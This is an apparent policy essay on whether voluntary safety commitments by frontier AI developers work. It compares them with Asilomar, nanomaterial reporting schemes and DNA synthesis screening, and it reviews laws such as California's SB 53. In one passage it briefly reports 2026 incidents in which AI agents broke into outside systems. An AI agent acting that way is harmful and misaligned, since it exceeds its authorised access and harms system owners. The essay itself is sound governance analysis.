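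A programme's average effect also matters less for AI. A programme that cuts energy use by 5% across an industry is useful even if some members do nothing. But if the danger is that one company loses control of a powerful model, good behaviour by the other signatories may not make up for that company's failure.

An industry with few companies could have an advantage, because the companies can watch each other closely and notice breaches more easily. This was one reason the nuclear institute succeeded. But the government regulated nuclear operators' prices, so they faced little competition, and a regulator could shut them down. AI developers compete intensely, and no regulator stepped in when one of them missed its safety deadlines.

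## Case histories from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and gene synthesis

The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after decades of accidents and regulation. Frontier AI may be closer to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and gene synthesis, where people tried soft law while the risks were still mostly guesswork. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and apparently all of them kept to the pause. From 2006, British and then American officials asked companies for safety information about nanomaterials, but most makers of nanomaterials ignored them. In 2009, several companies that make DNA to order agreed to check what they were selling and to whom. Their scheme still exists, but it has never covered the whole market.

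### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. When the technique was new, some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg met to consider the danger. It recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research. All three followed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

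In *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

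Nobody inspected laboratories, so that judgement is based on the absence of any known breach. It is still fairly credible, because few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders mostly knew one another. Scientists also had little to gain from a secret experiment, since publishing it would have revealed the breach. The pause was also short, with the conference to decide what came next only seven months away.

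That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. Experiments that seemed riskier would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them.

The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and banned some experiments. The guidelines call for research institutions to set up biosafety committees to oversee the work, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Within two years, scientists had gone from trusting each other's promises to having a committee check their plans.

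The NIH guidelines were not law, but the agency could withdraw money from researchers who ignored them. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an attempt to treat two patients abroad without the required approval. The NIH penalised him the following year, and he lost some of his research funding. Companies that took no NIH money faced no such penalty and followed the guidelines voluntarily.

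The guidelines didn't settle the matter for the public. The month the NIH issued them, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory that would do moderately risky experiments. The city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended, and a board of mostly laypeople spent the autumn questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote this into a city ordinance the next month, which made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in Cambridge, regardless of who funded it.

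The residents' representatives in Cambridge evidently wanted more than the scientists' assurance, and they accepted the research once people they had chosen had examined it. The ordinance didn't drive the work away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But nobody measured trust in the city before and after, and one city may not represent the country.

Critics of Asilomar say it excluded the public and left scientists in control. Attendance was by invitation, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, published 25 years later, calls the participants an "elite group". The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the conference dealt mainly with how to do the experiments safely and hardly at all with whether people wanted them. Scientists and universities also had commercial interests. *Asilomar, Gene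 Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the field from the start, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the journalists made the meeting fairly open for its time, and that only specialists could have worked out the containment levels. But neither is a reason for specialists to have also decided which questions to ask. Narrow participation probably made compliance easier, because the people who had to follow the rules had helped write them, but it did nothing to reassure people in places like Cambridge, who had not been involved.

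From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, as the feared harms did not appear. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can keep a short, specific promise, but much weaker evidence that the promise prevented harm, because the experiments may never have been as dangerous as people feared.

### Reporting schemes for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A familiar chemical can behave differently at this scale, which makes it useful but may also make it harmful. By the mid-2000s companies were selling these materials, but regulators didn't know which ones, in what amounts or with what effects.

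Britain's environment department, Defra, proposed a voluntary reporting scheme to collect this information and inform later decisions about controls. It consulted more than 120 organisations and individuals and received 37 replies. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme provided that it didn't delay research into health and environmental effects. When the scheme opened in September 2006, the minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was "critical" that as many companies and organisations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The chairman of the industry's association called the scheme a very important step.

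Few companies took part in the UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported six submissions by April 2007, two of them from universities. Defra believed more were coming. Thirteen months later, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reported a total of nine, with none in the latest quarter. Defra was by then paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies that might have reported. The scheme closed in September 2008 with eleven submissions, nine from industry. Defra had still not published a final review by January 2009, according to the blog of the CSEP Library (2009), an American library on professional ethics.

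In the United States, the EPA opened a similar scheme, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, in January 2008. It asked companies to send in information they already had for the basic part of the program, and to help pay for new safety tests for the in-depth part. To promote the program, the EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and presented it at over 30 meetings. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part.

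After a year, the EPA evaluated the programme in its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). The agency said the programme "can be considered successful", mainly because officials now knew much more about what companies made and how they handled it. But few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment. The EPA also estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials probably on sale, and concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their products.

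The EPA estimated what was missing by comparing the submissions with a trade catalogue and an inventory of consumer products. The 90% figure is rough, because these sources included foreign suppliers and the catalogue did not separate research samples from commercial goods. But even if half of the materials the EPA counted were not on sale in the United States, and all the reported ones were, companies would have reported only 10 of every 50 materials on sale, leaving 80% missing. The Environmental Defense Fund drew the harsher conclusion from the same report in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), and it was right about the programme's main purpose.

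Meanwhile, the law was producing better results. American companies must notify the EPA before they make a chemical that is new to the market, and since 2005 the agency had reviewed more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials. It could then require respirators or tests, or limit releases into the environment. Officials also used what they learned from the voluntary programme to find several companies that should have filed notices and hadn't.

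Few companies took part because reporting gave officials information they might later use to regulate them, and companies lost nothing by staying silent. Nobody had a complete list of who made what, and neither government had said what it would do if participation was low.

An advisory committee had told the EPA that high participation in its programme would give the public "greater assurance" that companies were managing the materials responsibly. Participation was low, but even high participation would have reassured few Americans, because surveys at the time found that most had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

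Mandatory reporting followed slowly. France began to require annual declarations of nanomaterials in 2013, and the European Union added requirements for nanomaterials to its chemicals law that took effect in 2020. The EPA had said in its 2009 evaluation that it would consider using its legal powers to fill the gaps, but it didn't issue a reporting rule until January 2017. The rule required companies to report only information they already had or could reasonably obtain, so they didn't have to run new tests.

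### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to a sequence the customer sends them. Researchers use it to develop vaccines and drugs, but somebody could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think companies probably took the story as a warning that real misuse would badly damage the whole industry.

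Seven companies formed a first consortium that summer to prevent misuse and influence regulation. A 2004 law on smallpox had alarmed them because they thought it could make them criminally liable for filling an innocent order. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Competition nearly produced a weaker screening standard in 2009. A group of mostly German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a faster and cheaper but less thorough method, a fully automatic check against a chosen list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC),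 whose protocol included expert review. Criticism from within a small industry therefore stopped the cheaper method from becoming the standard, at a time when no law required any screening.

Under the protocol, a member compares each order with databases of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If software flags an order, an expert decides whether to accept it, investigate it further or refuse it. Members also keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities. In 2010 the US health department issued similar voluntary guidance. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most suppliers followed it.

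The consortium's claims about its coverage have hardly changed. Its founding announcement, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five members' share of world capacity at about 80%. A later notice, in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, said the consortium had "grown to represent approximately 80%". Both could be true if the market grew as fast as the membership. However, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an American consortium of engineering biologists, says nobody knows what share of commercial DNA companies actually screen.

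Capacity is also a poor measure of safety, because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier. The share of companies that screen matters more, and it is probably lower, since small suppliers screen less consistently than large ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, still lists screening by more than 80% of companies as a goal for 2030.

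Screening adds to a company's costs on every sale because it requires software and expensive experts. These costs have grown as a share of the price because DNA has become much cheaper to make. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* attributes much of the expense to ambiguous matches, which someone has to review because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, add that a careful supplier may lose customers who want quick delivery and few questions. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law that would make all their competitors screen too, as one would expect from companies that already bear the cost.

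Outsiders can't easily tell which suppliers keep the promise. Beal and Alexanian point out that there is no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens effectively. Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies for *Screening State of Play* and found that practices varied, which they attributed to the lack of standard oversight. That year, researchers placed test orders that they thought suppliers should have stopped, and most suppliers filled them. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly and called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders were linked to prominent laboratories. Without an agreed standard, the test couldn't settle whether any supplier had broken the promise.

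No survey appears to show how the scheme affected public trust, and most people have probably never heard of it. Trust between suppliers, customers and officials matters more here. A supplier has to protect its customers' research secrets while being ready to report a customer to the police, and Epstein and colleagues say that companies are still working out how to balance the two.

### From guidance to conditions on funding

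The US government used research funding to reinforce the DNA companies' promise, as it had with recombinant DNA. It first broadened its voluntary guidance in October 2023. In 2024, the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within months, and they missed the deadline. Epstein and colleagues describe researchers who were unsure in the meantime which rules still applied.

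The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main changes. Suppliers will need certification and can no longer just declare that they comply. The government's standards institute will approve screening software and test suppliers itself. Researchers who buy from uncertified suppliers can lose their funding at once and be barred from new federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

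The policy does not cover buyers without federal research money. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) puts American buyers' share of world DNA purchases at 30% to 40%, and cites an estimate that federal money supports about 75% of American life-science research. If funded laboratories buy DNA in proportion to their share of research, the policy directly covers 23% to 30% of world purchases. The true figure may be lower, because drug companies also buy a great deal of DNA with their own money. The indirect effect could be larger, since a supplier that has to screen some customers' orders may find it simpler to screen all orders.

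Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027. China has no national guidance, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the IGSC.

### Four tests, and how frontier AI does on them

The three histories differ in how many people had to keep the promise, what they gave up to keep it, whether anyone would notice a breach, and what a government could do about one.

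| Test | Recombinant DNA | Nanomaterials | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few laboratories at first | Probably hundreds of companies | A few large suppliers and many small ones | About twenty Seoul signatories, plus some developers that never signed |
| Cost of compliance | A delay of months, then safer laboratories | Low for reporting, high for testing | Staff and lost customers, on every sale | Low for publishing a framework, possibly enormous for stopping |
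| Visibility of breaches | High, because scientists publish | Low, because nobody had a full list | Low without test orders | High for documents, low inside companies |
| Government leverage | Strong over funded researchers | Strong in law, but slow to be used | Strong over funded buyers from 2027 | Weak through research grants, possibly stronger through purchasing |

The small number of frontier AI developers is an advantage, because twenty companies can watch one another much as the early genetic engineers did, and the largest few matter most. But the scientists who paused in 1974 belonged to a single profession and expected to resume together, whereas AI developers are rivals in several countries, and most of the Chinese ones have published no safety framework. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can use the model without making any safety commitment.

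The Seoul promises differ in how hard they are to keep. Writing a safety framework takes about as much effort as reporting to the EPA, yet companies published frameworks more readily than makers of nanomaterials reported. This may be because the Seoul promise had named signatories and a deadline, so critics could see who was missing. The promise to stop at a danger threshold resembles the 1974 moratorium, except that the biologists gave up a few months of research and an AI company might give up billions of dollars with no date for resuming work. None of the three histories includes a voluntary promise that held when keeping it meant a loss anywhere near that large.

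Visibility is the most worrying of the four. A geneticist had to publish to benefit from an experiment, but an AI company can use a powerful model internally and profit from it without telling anyone. DNA suppliers' conduct is also hard to see, though less so, because outsiders can place test orders. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model after its release. Before then they need the company's permission, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators provide only part of the access they would want.

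Government leverage most clearly strengthened the promises about DNA. The NIH could cut off funding to the scientists who made recombinant DNA. That method is not available for AI companies, which mostly raise their money from investors and customers. The new DNA policy suggests another method, which is to put pressure on suppliers through their customers. A government could let its agencies and contractors buy AI only from companies that accept certified outside evaluation. This condition would probably have less force in AI, because its effect depends on how much those buyers spend. Federal money supports most American life-science research, whereas government is only one of many customers for AI.

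Together, the tests suggest that AI companies will usually keep promises to publish things but often break promises to hold back, unless somebody outside can see what they are doing and impose serious consequences for a breach. The cases in which AI companies' pledges came under pressure fit this pattern fairly well.

However, three hand-picked cases can't prove this. These technologies are famous partly because something notable happened, and nobody knows how many lesser-known promises succeeded or failed. The histories also don't show what would have happened without the promises. Biologists might have been careful anyway, and DNA companies had their own reasons to avoid a disaster. Three cases are also too few to show which of the four tests matters most. The recombinant DNA moratorium, for example, had few actors, high visibility and a powerful funder, and any of these could be why it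 held.

Another case could easily have changed the conclusion. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Few laboratories could have done it, and governments had plenty of power over them, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway and announced the births of twin girls in 2018. He had worked largely in secret, so low visibility could explain the breach, but with four tests to choose from, almost any outcome will fit at least one.

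## Whether voluntary promises delay binding law or lead to it

Critics of voluntary promises predict that they will satisfy the public and its representatives, who will then stop pressing for binding law. Supporters predict that companies, in keeping their promises, will work out useful standards, which legislators will later adopt. Both could be right, because critics are predicting when a law will pass and supporters are predicting what it will contain. American officials, for example, took nine years to move from requesting data on nanomaterials to requiring it, and the rule covered much the same kind of information as the voluntary programme.

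Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models self-regulation as a game between a company, activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. Without a regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott. When there is a regulator, it does so to pre-empt a rule, and activists boycott to make a rule more likely. The journal version adds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay can be worthwhile if companies solve the problem more cheaply than a government would, but Dana and Nadler point out in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that this depends on the companies making a genuine effort.

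### Experiments on demand for law

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that voluntary promises can pre-empt binding law. It reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. Participants first said how much they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary step companies could take and answered the same questions again.

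The voluntary programmes varied in depth and breadth. Companies would make plastic containers with 70% recycled content in a deep programme and 30% in a shallow one, and either all or half of the companies in the industry would take part.

Even modest programmes reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than the depth of their commitments. In simulations based on the experiments, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies joined a shallow programme, and 4% when all joined a deep one (Malhotra, 2019). The shallow programme therefore achieved about four-fifths of the deep one's reduction (52 of 64 percentage points), presumably at a much lower cost to the companies. Programmes that few companies joined apparently made little difference, even when the commitments were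 deep.

In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that people responded "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. In the published article, they made the weaker claim that the effects were strongest when all companies joined, which does not rule out some effect when fewer join.

Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and refers to companies' efforts on social problems.) They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population, and used real company pledges and real proposed laws.

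In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported or opposed a law requiring deposits on bottles. Coca-Cola had done both in different places, so the researchers didn't have to deceive anyone. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. People who read them thought Coca-Cola was more moral and credible, but were no more persuaded by its position on the law. A pledge can therefore make a company look better without giving it more political influence, at least over ordinary people.

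Kim and colleagues designed the second experiment to maximize the chance of finding an effect. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. All participants also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable.

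Reading about Walmart's efforts slightly raised support for regulation. People who read about them scored about three points higher out of 100 than people who didn't, and readers scored about five points higher afterward than before. Two opposing reactions seem to explain the small effect. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

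The difference between single companies and whole industries can't fully explain why the two papers disagree. Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, and Malhotra and colleagues found their largest effects when a whole industry joined. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points, a result only marginally distinguishable from chance.

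Part of the gap may come from how the researchers expressed their results. If 51 of 100 voters want a law and two of them change their minds, average opinion hardly moves but the law loses its majority. A simulation of which side wins can therefore show a large change where a survey shows a small one. A two-point shift would still rarely be enough to turn 68% into 16%, so the original effect on the public was probably either larger than the one Kim and colleagues found or partly due to chance.

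Unlike the 2018 team, Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, and they say their results reveal little about companies that lobby regulators directly or try to satisfy campaigners. If promises pre-empt laws mainly by persuading officials, the 2018 experiments are still the better evidence.

For AI, that makes the White House accord more likely than the Seoul commitments to delay legislation. Nearly all the leading American developers signed it, its terms are modest, and the officials who might otherwise propose a law helped arrange it. The accord does not seem to have reduced public demand for regulation. More Americans wanted additional regulation in October 2026, just after the signing, than in December 2025, although the incidents that led to the accord could have masked any reduction it caused.

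### From safety frameworks to legal duties

Much of the Seoul text is now a legal duty in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers agreed in December 2023, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 details how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must show officials that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts duties directly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

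| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give one to EU officials; publish a summary where needed | Publish one and comply with it |
| Danger thresholds | Company sets them and explains how | Company sets them and justifies them to officials | Company explains how it sets and assesses them |
| If the risk is too high | Don't develop or deploy | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No separate duty to stop |
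| Outside assessment | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Required, with exceptions | Explain how far outsiders took part |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons | Send them to officials with reasons | Publish them with reasons within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report to officials within days | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
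| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators noted that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This is the clearest evidence that voluntary practice led to a law, and the legislators acted because that practice had fallen short.

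New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

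Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further on outside assessment. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The promise to stop at a risk threshold has made less progress towards becoming law. The EU's Code includes it, but the company judges whether the risk is acceptable and has to defend that judgement to officials. In California, a company must stop at a threshold only if its own framework commits it to stopping. Legislators have therefore mainly written into law the duties that were easiest to keep voluntarily.

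A law that makes companies comply with their own safety frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that liability played a part, but any company's lawyers would now advise caution about a promise that could cost a million dollars if broken. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting minimum commitments for frameworks. SB 53 specifies only the subjects a framework must cover.

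OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* welcomes the matching state laws as "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard without Congress by copying one another. In its blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI lists the White House commitments, the EU's Code and the three state laws as its "building blocks". Supporters predicted that voluntary promises would lead to binding law in this way, though OpenAI also benefits if other states copy rules it already follows.

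### Broken promises as deceptive practices

A public promise can have legal force even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

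The FTC has used this power to enforce companies' promises about privacy. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. The company didn't have to make that promise, but once it had, breaking it was an offence. A first case usually ends with an order and no fine, and the large penalties come if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order.

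Frontier safety promises fit this test less well. A customer who uses a chatbot to write letters may never have heard of the Seoul commitments, so the FTC would struggle to show that a breach affected the customer's choice. It would have a better case if a business had bought a model because of the developer's safety framework. Vague wording helps the company, as does a clause that lets it change its policy. The FTC could most easily act against a specific false statement about a product on sale, such as a claim that outside experts tested a model before release when nobody had.

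No regulator appears to have brought a case against a frontier developer for breaking a commitment made in Seoul or at the White House. Regulators have brought deception cases against companies that sell AI, but mainly over claims about what their products could do. In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay of falsely advertising a "robot lawyer", and Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its software for summarising hospital patients' records. The FTC also began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over privacy and false statements about people.

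SB 53 makes such a case much easier in California. The law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, so the state's attorney general doesn't have to find a consumer who relied on such a statement.

### Company promises and export controls in Washington

The federal government has long presented company promises as a step towards law. When the Biden administration announced the first White House commitments in July 2023, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress passed none, and Biden relied on an executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

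Trump issued his own order on 2 June 2026. The White House had earlier dropped a mild draft with the same title, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The order set up what Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models, but taking part is voluntary. It also states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published by Just Security, calls this clause the most important in the order.

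Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, but BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* attributes their use here to concerns about what the models could do in cyberattacks.

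The administration therefore preferred promises to a statute but did not give up coercion. When six companies signed the White House accord in September, they knew that officials could take a model off the market within days. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the companies do what they promised in the accord, fear of another withdrawal may explain their behavior as well as the promises do.

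However, export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law, because developers don't know in advance what would trigger them and the public can't see the reasons for a decision. Londono (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argued that the arrangement might be worse than an "FDA for AI", the licensing agency that opponents of regulation usually fear most. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, so he isn't arguing for stricter control.

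Pressure for a statute has continued. The Republican senator Ted Cruz responded to the June order by saying that "it's Congress's turn", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The administration has its own outline for legislation, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* describes as light on detail and aimed at replacing differing state rules with one federal baseline. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's would require official approval before an advanced model is released, but none of the three has become law.

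At least one signatory of the accord, OpenAI, has also asked for mandatory national rules. Its statement on federal policy says that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments." This counts against the simplest version of the pre-emption theory, in which companies make promises to avoid any law. They may instead be trying to influence which law is passed.

### A non-binding call for binding tests

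Some governments outside the United States have used a declaration to ask for law. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want mandatory testing before a model is released and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

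Signatories to the Call included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Call is not binding, and its signatories can require tests only through their own laws or the EU's.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway backed this Call. Seven weeks later they also backed the Paris Call, which contains a heavily qualified promise on independent testing. The wording was probably softer because the companies were present in Paris. The four governments may have seen the second text as an addition to the first, since the Paris signatories described it as a continuation. But a company can point out that governments which had asked for mandatory tests later signed a text without them. If those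 governments still pass testing laws, the Paris text will have done no harm.

### What the order of events can show

There is good evidence that legislators borrowed from voluntary practice after the Seoul summit, because they used the same concepts and California's legislators said they had done so. This doesn't show that they needed the summit. The EU had agreed on its AI Act five months before the summit. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill in February 2024 that would have required developers to write safety protocols, and Newsom vetoed it that September. The first company frameworks also came before the Seoul commitments. Without the summit, legislators might have written similar laws from those examples, though perhaps fewer companies would have been ready to comply.

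Evidence of delay is weaker. Congress has passed no frontier safety law since the 2023 commitments, as critics would predict, but it had passed none before them either. Lobbying, party divisions and fear of losing a race with China could each explain the lack of a law. State legislators in California, New York and Illinois heard the same promises and legislated anyway, so promises may serve only as an excuse for politicians who were already reluctant to act.

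The latest events are especially hard to interpret. Within a few weeks of the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, there was an accord, an international call and new interest in legislation. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of the three state laws called these incidents "a warning shot to us all". If the same alarm produced both the promises and the bills, the order in which they came is weak evidence of whether the first caused or delayed the second.

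An experiment could help answer this question. Researchers could brief many state legislators on a proposed AI safety law, mention the White House accord to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' support for the law. The 2018 study suggests that officials will take part in such research. Historians could also search committee records for legislators who cited company promises as their reason to drop or weaken a bill.

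### Self-regulation or enforceable standards

Londono makes Cato's case for letting companies act before the government does. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Elsewhere, he argues that the government should avoid rigid rules that could hold back a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. The argument has some force, because a test written into law in 2023 would probably be useless for 2026 models.

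A binding law needn't be rigid. California requires developers to have a framework and follow it, but lets them revise its technical contents as models change. The risk that rules will become outdated is a reason to leave technical details out of the statute, but it doesn't show that the duty itself should be voluntary. The chemical industry's record on pollution suggests that self-regulation works worst when the damage falls on people outside the company.

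In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues for enforcement. He welcomes AI companies' offers to admit outside evaluators but points out that the companies have often paid those evaluators and hired away their staff. He wants the companies to fund evaluation through an independent nonprofit. He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, probably under the Commerce Department, that could certify evaluators and set and enforce rules. Without independent funding and guaranteed access, he argues, neither the public nor American allies will regard the evaluations as legitimate.

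Nguyen's model resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) urges caution about copying FINRA. He would limit new AI governance to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. American courts have also questioned how much power a private body may use without government review. Congress could address this concern by letting the Commerce Department review every penalty, but that would make the body slower and give politicians more influence over it.

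A harder problem for Nguyen is that nobody has shown such a body would raise public trust. Most Americans have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, but they might also see a company-funded body as the industry judging itself. Nguyen notes that many American businesses are exploring open-weight models from Chinese developers, whom such a body couldn't bind. His answer to the limits of government is for large buyers, such as banks and hospitals, to control how fast they adopt AI, which they could start doing without waiting for Congress.

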